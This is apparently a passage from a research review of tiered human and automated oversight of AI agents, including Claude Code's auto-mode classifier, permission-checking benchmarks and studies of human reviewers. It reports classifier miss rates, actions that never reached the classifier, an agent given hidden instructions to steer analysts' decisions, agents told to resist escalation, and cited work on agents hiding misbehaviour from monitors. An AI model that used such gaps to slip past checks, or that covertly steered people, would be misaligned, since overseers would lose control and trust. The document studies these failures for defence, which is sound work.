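| | Tiered | Full checks on every task | Tiered, without the critic | One agent, no checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | 88.9% | 85.2% | 79.3% | 62.4% |
| Unreviewed risky errors | 0.5% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 12.8% |
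| Average time | 22.4 s | 42.1 s | 20.8 s | 18.5 s |
| Average model cost | $0.041 | $0.098 | $0.039 | $0.042 |

Compared with full checks on every task, tiering reduced cost by 58% and time by 47%. Pan and Hou attribute its higher success rate to fewer timeouts and fewer unnecessary interruptions on simple tasks. They do not explain who judged success, or how they repeated tasks under each alternative when those tasks change live records.

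Pan and Hou define the error rate as the rate of high-risk operations that no person or system reviewed. Unlike a miss rate, it leaves out operations that the critic reviewed and wrongly approved. Full checks on every task should therefore produce an error rate of zero, and the paper does not explain the 0.6%. If the percentages refer to all 537 tasks, 0.5% and 0.6% each amount to about three tasks, too few to show that either system is safer.

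The rates for the separate tiers don't match the headline figure of 0.5% either. They were 1.2% in Light, 0.3% in Standard and zero in Full, which average about 0.75% when weighted by each tier's share of tasks. Nearly nine-tenths of that average comes from the Light tier, which handled 55% of the tasks. Sorting errors would probably do the most damage there, because no critic or verifier checks a risky task that starts in Light unless it is moved to a higher tier. Pan and Hou estimate that about 3.4% of tasks start in the wrong tier.

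AgentRunner's tiers mostly allocate review by machines. When the gateway rates a tool call as medium or high risk, the task waits until a person confirms the call. The paper does not report how often this happened, how long people took or how many errors they caught. The savings are in computing and waiting time, so they are weak evidence that tiering reduces reviewer load. Removing the critic had a larger effect, raising the rate of unreviewed risky errors from 0.5% to 6.3%, although some rise is unavoidable because the measure counts missing reviews.

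### High risk with high confidence

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tests a medical system whose agents play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist in three tiers. Each agent assesses a case and separately reports the level of risk (low, medium, high or critical) and its confidence in that assessment. It also gives its reasons and says whether it recommends escalation. A case can move up if any agent in the tier recommends it or the tier agrees on it as a group. The next tier may accept the case or return it with feedback.

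The system can also ask for a human clinician, and these requests were often associated with higher confidence among its agents. Agents that triggered human review while more than 90% confident had mostly rated the risk as high or critical. An agent can be confident that a case is dangerous, so a rule that escalates only when confidence is low would miss some of the cases that most need a clinician.

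In the same study, removing the three agents in the first tier reduced safety scores more than removing any other tier. Using the strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones in later tiers worked almost as well as using the strongest models everywhere. This makes sense if later tiers review only what the first tier sends them. Designers who use a cheap model in the first tier and save the best one for escalated cases may therefore be better off doing the reverse.

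Kim and colleagues report that their system scored better than other methods on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks, and that feedback from clinicians raised its accuracy on medical triage from 40% to 60%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the cases were benchmark questions, not patients. The study is stronger evidence that confidence can be a poor guide to risk than that such a system would work well in a hospital.

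### Claude Code's auto mode

Many developers already use a tiered system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its original manual mode, the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, fixed rules and a second model decide instead. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, describes auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions in recent versions. The sequence is as follows:

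1. Rules set by the user or organisation come first. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a "deny" rule blocks an action and an explicit "ask" rule brings up a prompt before the classifier sees it.
2. Tools that only read or search can run without further review, and so can edits to files inside the project, because version control lets the user inspect and reverse them.
3. A classifier, which is a separate model, reviews the rest, including shell commands, web access and changes outside the project. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same evidence again, this time with written reasoning.
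4. The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, lists four groups of actions that the classifier blocks by default: destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on untrusted sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. The user can authorise some of these actions, but a vague request such as "clean up my branches" does not count as permission to delete a batch of branches.

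Some actions never get automatic approval. In auto mode, deleting critical directories always requires a prompt, as does using any tool that an organisation has set to "ask". In August 2026, Anthropic also described "hard denies", actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. To send them, a user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

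In March 2026, the full system missed 17% of 52 risky actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, and it stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The quick first stage alone missed 6.6% and stopped 8.5%, so the second stage removed most of the false alarms but let through more risky actions. Because the sample had only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. By August, changes to the classifier had reduced its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. These rates are not comparable with the March figure. Auto mode had also stopped 89% of planted dangerous commands in a trial against human testers by then.

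If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, auto mode at the March rates would stop about 8 of them and about 40 harmless ones. Sending the objection back to the agent keeps those 40 mistaken blocks from interrupting anyone, as long as the agent finds another way to do the task.

An independent test gave much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran three coding agents on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests deliberately left the scope unclear. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files from a range of projects without mentioning that it should touch only the user's own. The researchers labelled an action as out of scope if it affected anything the task's answer key did not allow. They then gave the checkers the same actions again with one added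 sentence stating whose files, which environment and which component the agent could change:

| Checker | Missed, original request | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Missed, scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 42% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 92% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 80% | 29% | 20% | 2% |

Those figures come from replayed actions. During the original runs, Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%). In two replays, it missed 10 and 16 of the same 24, so chance affects the percentages considerably.

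The test itself partly explains the high miss rates. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the broken rule appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned, so no checker could have known it, though a cautious one could have asked. Adding one sentence that stated the scope lowered the miss rates, which suggests that missing rules were a larger problem than weak judgement. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. But the added sentences came from the answer key and were complete, whereas a real user's instructions would often be less precise.

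### Harm in routine-looking work

A request may look the same whether or not the action is allowed. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in companies, contains pairs of situations in which the same action is authorised in only one. In 140 of its 142 tasks, everything the agent receives at the start is identical in both situations. A program that sorts tasks by their text alone must give both the same label, so it gets one wrong.

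The same is true of computer commands. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes the standard command, "make clean && make". A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes only temporary files, while in another it also deletes the source code and its history. Classifying the command as routine would suit the first project but badly underestimate the possible harm in the second.

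Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace before approving it. A program records which files changed, which secrets the command read and whether it tried to reach the network. A model then compares this record with the user's request. The system keeps the changes if the model approves and otherwise restores the earlier state.

They tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Each task was paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The figure was 62.7% with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper in its place. These runs used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so they test auto mode's design more than Anthropic's product.

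Showing the approving model a command's effects mattered more than making it strict. In a version of Caper outside Claude Code, the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it had only the conversation and the command, and 1.0% when it had the report of effects. Asking it to predict the effects from the files also reduced harm, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins. The report raised the cost per task only from $0.017 to $0.019.

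A trial run works only if someone can contain its effects. Caper cuts off the network during the trial, so an email or a payment cannot go through. Tools that take such actions need their own preview. AgentRunner's gateway supports previews, and a shop's refund tool could list every account and amount before any money moves.

### Small actions that add up

An agent with a limit of $100 per refund can pay out $24,000 in 300 refunds of $80. Each payment belongs in a light tier, but together they are as serious as the recall in the shop's table, which needs approval. The shop therefore needs to combine limits on single actions with limits on running totals, such as the amount paid to one customer in a month or by all its agents in a day. If each agent counts only its own payments, several agents can together exceed a limit while each agent's total stays below it.

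Auto mode partly addresses this problem by judging a chain of commands as one action. Its limits of three and twenty count only actions the classifier has blocked, so a long series of approved actions never triggers them. Mo's limit on experiments or computing hours, however, forces a human check even if every step looked acceptable. Wu and colleagues note that Caper could also miss a harmful change spread over several commands that look harmless individually.

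### Agents that grade their own risk

If an agent chooses the tier for its own work, the same misunderstanding can affect both the action and the check. An agent that mistakes a customer database for a test copy will propose deleting it and rate the deletion as low-risk. When Kim and colleagues instructed some of their medical agents to favour low risk ratings and resist escalation, safety scores fell as the share of these agents grew.

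AgentRunner's worker cannot approve its own writes or lower its tier, but another language model chooses the starting tier. The trigger for writing tools is more dependable, because the software detects which tool the worker selected regardless of how the worker judges the risk. Auto mode removes the agent's messages from the record before the classifier receives it, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, including those messages and the tools' results made the classifier worse at catching risky actions.

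Removing the results can also hide information the classifier needs. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier search. Yang and colleagues tested this with nine models and a common checking procedure. When given the scope but not the earlier results, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations. With the results, they missed 4%. The gateway could also look up the owner and pass the name to the classifier.

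A separate checker can also misuse risk ratings. Codex's checker rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one replay with the scope stated, it rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk. Its explanations for nearly all of those 16 mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. A low risk tier can justify a lighter check on whether the user gave permission, but it cannot justify approving an action after the checker has found that permission is missing.

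### Tiers that go out of date

People change the rules to avoid interruptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. Most of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost anything, and the share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A rule that someone adds to run one harmless script can later allow a destructive one. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules until the user switches to another mode.

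The agent's tools may also change while the tiers stay the same. If a shop's "update order" tool gains the ability to issue refunds, an action staff once considered harmless can now move money. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested an early version of auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Yang and colleagues report that in those tests, many actions that changed a system's state never reached the classifier. A team should therefore score a tool again whenever its abilities or permissions change, and keep new tools in the strictest tier until it has scored them.

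Replacing the checking model can also upset the tiers, even if the new model is stronger. When Yang and colleagues replaced the model in Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the new model had refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and the system treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134, an increase that the miss rate alone would not show.

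Past results can help keep tiers current. AgentRunner's 30-day failure rate rises when a type of task starts to go wrong, but only if someone notices the failures. Pan and Hou also plan to let the verifier recommend a lighter tier for future tasks when it finds that a Full-tier task only read data. The Light tier has no verifier to recommend a stricter tier, so the system would detect excessive strictness more readily than excessive leniency.

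## What human reviewers catch and how to help them

Sending the riskiest work to a person helps only if people catch errors that the automated checks missed. Researchers have measured how well people approve single commands, make judgement calls with an agent's advice, and read the trace of a run. The results are mostly discouraging, and few proposed remedies have supporting evidence.

### Approving commands one at a time

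Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for its trial of planted dangerous commands, published in August 2026. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Each tester saw one dangerous command, which appeared only in the text of the prompt, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

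| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either the testers or auto mode were enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 it allowed. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of 6. Commands that auto mode wrongly allows probably tend to look harmless to people too.

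The 89.6% combines two separate sets of verdicts. In a real system with both checks, a person would see far fewer prompts and might read each one more carefully. The testers' overall catch rate was 17% early in a session, before it fell to about 5%. Even if people caught 17% of the commands that auto mode allowed, the total would rise only to about 91%.

Fatigue is a natural explanation for the decline, but it may not be the only one. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

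The trial has limits besides Anthropic's interest in the result. The testers worked on unfamiliar code in which they had no stake, and a developer protecting their own database might be more careful. On the other hand, people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. A team would also want to know the false-alarm rates for the testers and auto mode, which Anthropic does not give for this trial.

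The trial also tested only one kind of error, a visibly dangerous command. If a refund is wrong because of a message in another system, an employee who remembers the message could do better than a classifier that never sees it. When Yang and colleagues tested auto mode on requests that left out whose files the agent could touch, it missed more than half of the out-of-scope actions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The share was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

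This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode instead of being randomly assigned one. Auto mode was not yet the default, and those who switched it on may have been more skilled or had safer work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, including 24 with serious harm, and the pipeline flagged every harmful one. If it flagged 381 sessions in manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe.

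Many users do not review commands at all. Of Claude Code's users, 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users who see the prompts approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, but it means reviewers get very little practice at rejecting them.

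Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems. Its own trial is a reason not to request that review through one more prompt in a long series.

### Following the agent's judgement

The right response to a dangerous command is to refuse it, but much open-ended work also contains choices that competent people could reasonably make either way. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an expert who hands such work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter.

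*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), which Anthropic published in October 2026, tested this assumption in a randomised trial. The trial recruited 50 analysts who practise causal inference, the estimation of a programme's effects from data. Each analyst used Claude Code to study a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised advice for farms that signed up. The analyst had to estimate how much the advice raised productivity and recommend whether to offer it to every farm or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

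The task contained five decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list:

| Decision | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels, adjusting for differences between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
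| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the programme | Offer it to every farm |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent received this assignment in instructions that the participant could not see. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the instructions also required the agent to stay honest, not falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position.

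On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other, which was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them.

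The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its leaning moved the choice by 17 points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.069). However, the leanings assigned for the analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdagdelen and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs confirmation. If it holds, an agent can largely determine a conclusion by influencing the steps that lead to it, and a person who reviews only the conclusion will be too late to prevent this.

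Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views. Participants who had always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as the rest.

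Experienced people often fail to notice such influence. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents property listings with altered prices. The estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, relied on the listed price as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted relying on it, while the professionals mostly denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement. In the cooperative trial, neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the AI agent's influence. As Turner notes, asking people how much they relied on AI therefore only partly reveals its influence.

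This failure differs from approving a dangerous command, where someone can point to the command and show that the reviewer was wrong. In the trial, neither option was wrong, so a reviewer looking for errors would find nothing to correct. The organisation still loses a second opinion. A manager's signature is normally evidence that someone with their own judgement considered the question, but it is much weaker evidence if the manager would have signed the opposite recommendation just as readily.

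The problem grows when many people use the same model. In a check without assigned leanings, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Several teams could reach the same conclusion because they used the same model, and each could mistake the others' agreement for independent confirmation.

The trial has clear limits. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, which may have made it more persuasive than usual. The trial used only one task, with artificial data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Almost a third of them had at most two years of experience in analysis. Following advice on a question with two defensible answers can be sensible, so the trial cannot show that anyone made a bad decision.

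It also doesn't suggest that the analysts should have worked alone. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 to 65 minutes with AI. A team could gain a great deal from the agent's technical work and still want people to make the judgement calls.

### Reading the trace of a run

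Someone who wants to judge independently can read what the agent did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Washington ran three studies, with 12 participants each, to test how much this helps. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web and runs code. It shows the user a plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

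In the first study, employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks at once. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 for the pizza, 5 of 10 for the recipes and 10 of 12 for the aquarium passes. These joint results do not give a miss rate for the people alone.

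The errors were small but changed the result. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The log showed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent did not scroll to the appetiser section, although its heading was visible on the screen. An omission like this is hard to find in a trace, because a trace lists only the actions the agent took.

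Participants liked having screenshots and summaries when they returned to a run after doing something else. But they found the full trace long and repetitive, and some had trouble resuming where they had left off. Their idea of a correct result also changed as they watched. For example, one participant noticed an error and decided it was acceptable.

The second study used finished runs in which the agent had answered a question. Participants judged whether the answer was right using one of three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's process, an answer with citations, or a specification of what the task required. They found the most errors with the specification, which they also liked best, fewer with the citations, and the fewest with the flowchart.

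People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows sensible steps but not whether the agent carried them out properly. However, participants felt lost when the process was left out altogether.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They report the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples:

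| Outcome with the new interface | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 (faster) |
| Accuracy | 0.18 (no meaningful change) |
| Confidence in the agent when the participant missed an error | 0.85 (higher) |

With 12 participants, these estimates are rough, and the data are consistent with either a moderate gain in accuracy or a small loss. The increase in confidence is still a reason for caution. A company that tried such an interface would see faster reviews and more confident reviewers, and could easily conclude that checking had improved unless it counted the errors they found.

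### Designing a better approval request

Suppose the shop's agent proposes to refund the coat returned on 8 April, more than a week late. The only sign that the deadline was extended is the employee's message of 20 March, "don't worry, take your time". A poor approval request would read "The deadline was extended. Refund $80?" This presents the agent's interpretation as a fact and gives the reviewer nothing to check it against.

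A better request would take the reviewer through the case in this order:

1. The reviewer sees the customer's request, the dates and the complete message, and answers one question: did this message extend the deadline to 8 April or later?
2. The screen shows the acceptance criteria and whether the refund meets each one, with a link to the record that proves it.
3. It lists the agent's assumptions and what the agent looked for without finding. For example, the agent may have found no other promise in the shop's emails but had no access to notes of phone calls.
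4. It shows the agent's recommendation and the best argument for the opposite decision. If the reviewer now wants to change their first answer, they write down why.

The reason to ask for the reviewer's view first comes from the cooperative trial, where the agent usually spoke first. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's position or present the best argument for each option. Having a view protects reviewers only partly, since participants who had already taken a side still gave way 60% of the time when the agent opposed it. But saving the reviewer's first answer lets the shop see how often the agent changes it. If reviewers switch to the agent's side in most disagreements, the shop knows that their approval adds little. It can then check whether they switched because the agent had found something they had overlooked or merely because it sounded sure.

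People can do some of this without new software. KIberblick recommends that they write down which way they lean before prompting the agent, ask it for the best argument against its own suggestion, and record which alternatives they examined themselves. Turner proposes standing instructions that make the agent state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

Criteria and assumptions come before the agent's account of its work because participants in the Microsoft and Washington studies found more errors when they worked from a specification than from a description of the process. The new interface had only a weak effect on accuracy, so a list of criteria is not enough, and the reviewer also has to compare each criterion with a record. If every line has a green tick beside it, many reviewers will probably approve without opening any links. One could leave the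 status of the most important criterion blank for the reviewer to fill in after opening the evidence.

Each link should lead to the original record. In the pizza order, the agent's log was wrong and the basket on the restaurant's site was right. For the refund, the links should lead to the customer's order and the employee's actual message, with enough of the surrounding conversation to show which order the message concerned.

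A request like this may take a few minutes of the reviewer's time, so the shop has to reserve it for decisions that matter and can't use it for every coat exchange. Claude Code's users seem willing to take that time when the question is substantial. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action.

Attention doesn't explain all of this difference, because most single actions are safe and users often reject a plan just to ask for changes before the work begins. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee good judgement later. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent to the right degree. Still, users can judge a plan from their own knowledge of the goal, but they may be unable to judge a long shell command at all.

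For the shop, a sensible approach would be to agree on the plan for an unusual task, let rules and critics check the routine steps, and return to a person when a choice would change the result. Some choices are too minor to justify stopping the run but still matter to someone reading the result. The agent can collect these and list them at the end.

### Finding the decisions that a person should see

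Somebody or something has to pick those choices out of a long trace. AgentMonBench, the benchmark that Sun and colleagues built, tests whether models can do this for software projects. It has three parts:

- *SilentSwap* contains the hidden changes that contradict a project's documentation without failing its tests. The model has to find them.
- *SpecGAP* removes requirements from the description of a task. The model has to find behaviour in the finished software that the remaining description does not settle. In one example, the missing requirement is a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which can reverse the ranking of the models that a program compares.
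- *FeedbackTrace* uses 100 real sessions between developers and coding agents. The model sees the session up to the point where the developer objected to something. It has to identify the decision that the developer should have checked and the evidence for it.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first with direct access to the material and then with a tool that organises it using fixed rules instead of a language model. The tool splits a trace into small pieces and keeps the original text and location of each. It groups the pieces that belong to one activity, such as a request, the agent's action and its response, and connects related activities. The model reads the organised version and reports the decisions a user should verify, with pointers to the original text.

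The tool helped most models, but they still missed a lot. On the real sessions, the average score for identifying the decision rose from 0.42 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best score was 0.52. In most settings, the models also got better at locating the evidence. A pointer to the right passage lets reviewers check a warning without reading the whole trace.

The real sessions test monitors only on decisions that a developer noticed and objected to, so a monitor gets no credit for finding a bad decision that everyone overlooked, which would be the most useful kind to find. The main experiments also measure the models' reports, not how people use them. Sun and colleagues describe five research tasks in which the tool supported a user's review, but only as illustrations. People might still take a list of flagged decisions as a sign that everything else was fine.

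### Attention and skill over time

Even a well-designed review takes time, and agents can produce work faster than people can read it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic, which uses agents for most kinds of work, in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. This estimate doesn't include the time needed to open the files, check the claims and think about the choices.

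Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as monitoring agents' output and building tools to see what agents are doing. According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' work. This supports Shi and DiFranzo's argument that delegating work moves the labour of checking elsewhere.

Agents also spend much of their time idle. According to the Korean summary, agents spent about 80% of interactive session time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the figure as the share of session delays caused by waiting for human input, which is a different measure. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reads the study as the Korean summary does and says agents wait longer than they work. Hochstein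 adds that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This question is important for planning reviews because a waiting agent may cost very little, but a manager who sees idle agents as waste will push people to approve faster.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's code has not suffered. The Korean summary reports that employees deleted or reverted agent-written code about as often as human-written code. This comparison would not count faults that nobody has noticed, which are the ones a hurried reviewer fails to catch.

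Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of agents makes people worse at checking them. They start from the "irony of automation", which Bainbridge described in 1983. The better an automated system works, the less often its operator has to act, and the less prepared the operator is when the system fails. Operators lose track of the situation because they no longer take part in it. Over time they also lose skill, because they stop gathering evidence and weighing alternatives themselves.

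Agents make review harder because the user has to pursue a goal, approve actions, judge results and foresee side effects all at once. Most approvals are routine, so people start to judge quickly and automatically, and they find it hard to switch to slow, careful thought when an unusual case comes up. New staff may never develop the skill needed for review if agents do the tasks that would have taught it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach future agents that poor work is good.

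Theirs is a position paper, and much of the research behind it concerns older kinds of automation or chatbots. The warning about new situations and slow loss of skill is plausible for agents, but nobody has yet followed a group of reviewers for years to see whether they catch fewer errors.

A small study suggests that expertise affects how people work with agents. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with different levels of data-science expertise used the same agent on an assessment that a large US company gives to job applicants. Participants who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less of the task.

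Experts therefore seem better at catching invalid work, although experience did little to protect analysts from a persuasive and defensible suggestion. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without software that helps to detect cancer. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting the difficult cancers when they used the software. Six is a small group, but the result suggests that even the best reviewers may need help from the design of the task.

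Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies developing agents add pauses at important points and help people regain their understanding of a run before they decide. They say organisations that use agents should train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them between tasks and keep their professional skills in use. In the shop, an employee might review difficult refunds for an hour and then answer customers directly. They might also decide some refunds each week without the agent to maintain their knowledge of the returns policy.

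### Which remedies researchers have tested

One randomised trial found a large benefit from giving reviewers better help. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) studied security analysts who decide whether emails reported by colleagues are really phishing. Some analysts worked with an agent that sorted the queue and explained its verdict on each email. They found up to 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as the control group, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. Both the sorting and the explanations contributed.

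Microsoft was testing its own product, and the task was easier to define than most open-ended work, because each email either is phishing or isn't. Some of the gain in speed comes from the sorting alone, since an analyst who starts with the most suspicious emails will find more phishing per minute even without judging any email better. The gain in accuracy may come partly from analysts accepting the verdicts of a good agent, which would be useful to the company but would not show that analysts can catch the agent's mistakes.

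The evidence for the other remedies is thinner:

| Remedy | Test with people | Result or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Show requirements and assumptions | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 participants | Faster error finding, no meaningful gain in accuracy, more confidence in missed errors |
| Link the answer to its evidence | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 participants | More errors found than with a flowchart, fewer than with a specification |
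| Sort the queue and explain each verdict | Bono, randomised trial | Faster and more accurate, on a task with right answers |
| Replace routine prompts with an automatic check | Anthropic, 1,053 testers | The check caught far more than people did. Whether people do better on the prompts that remain is untested |
| Have a model pick out decisions for review | Sun and colleagues, five illustrative cases | Measured on models only |
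| Ask for the reviewer's view first, or argue both sides | None in the cooperative trial, which varied only the agent's leaning | A proposal based on its results |
| Rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue, keep skills in use | None by Mitchell and colleagues | Proposals based on research into other kinds of automation |

A shop could test the rule that reviewers give their own view before seeing the agent's argument, using old refund cases that depended on a vague message. Half of the managers would see the agent's argument at the start, and the other half only after they had answered. In each group, the agent would argue for the refund in half of the cases and against it in the rest. If the decisions of managers who answer first match the agent's argument less often, the rule is worth the extra minutes. To learn whether the rule also helps managers catch mistakes, the shop would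 need cases with known errors.

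## Choosing between reviewing everything and reviewing by tier

Rules and critics that are cheap to run can check every output, so the choice between uniform and tiered review is mostly about how to use people's time. If a shop's agent handles 1,000 cases a week, the staff can review all of them briefly or some of them carefully.

### The best case for each policy

Uniform review needs no risk score, so a bad refund can't skip review because someone mistook it for routine. It is also easy to run. Jarmak calls uniform friction, such as the same extra question before every approval, administratively simple, though it uses up reviewers' patience on decisions that did not need it.

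Treating cases alike can also be a matter of fairness. A $20 refund may be trivial to the shop but important to the customer, who gets less protection from the agent's mistakes if staff check only large sums.

The case for uniform review is strongest when the agent is new. Staff do not yet know which tasks the agent gets wrong, so any tiers they set would be guesses. If they review every case or a random sample, they learn how often the agent fails at each kind of work. With tiered review, they would learn mostly about the top tier.

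Tiered review directs reviewers' attention to the work where errors would do the most harm, and it limits how much their workload grows. Jarmak argues that when people review everything, an agent's output can increase until they skim, the queue stalls or the team weakens the check. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) in which people saw only the cases an automated monitor had flagged. Detection improved by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The agents in that experiment were hiding misbehaviour, so the gain for ordinary mistakes could be larger or smaller.

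### Counting the harm that escapes

One way to compare the policies is to estimate how much harm each lets through:

Expected escaped harm = the sum, over all cases, of (chance of an error) × (harm it would do) × (chance that nobody catches it)

The last factor depends on whether anyone reviews the case and how well they do it. If staff review a fifth of the cases and catch 80% of the errors in them, they catch 16% of all errors and miss the other 84%.

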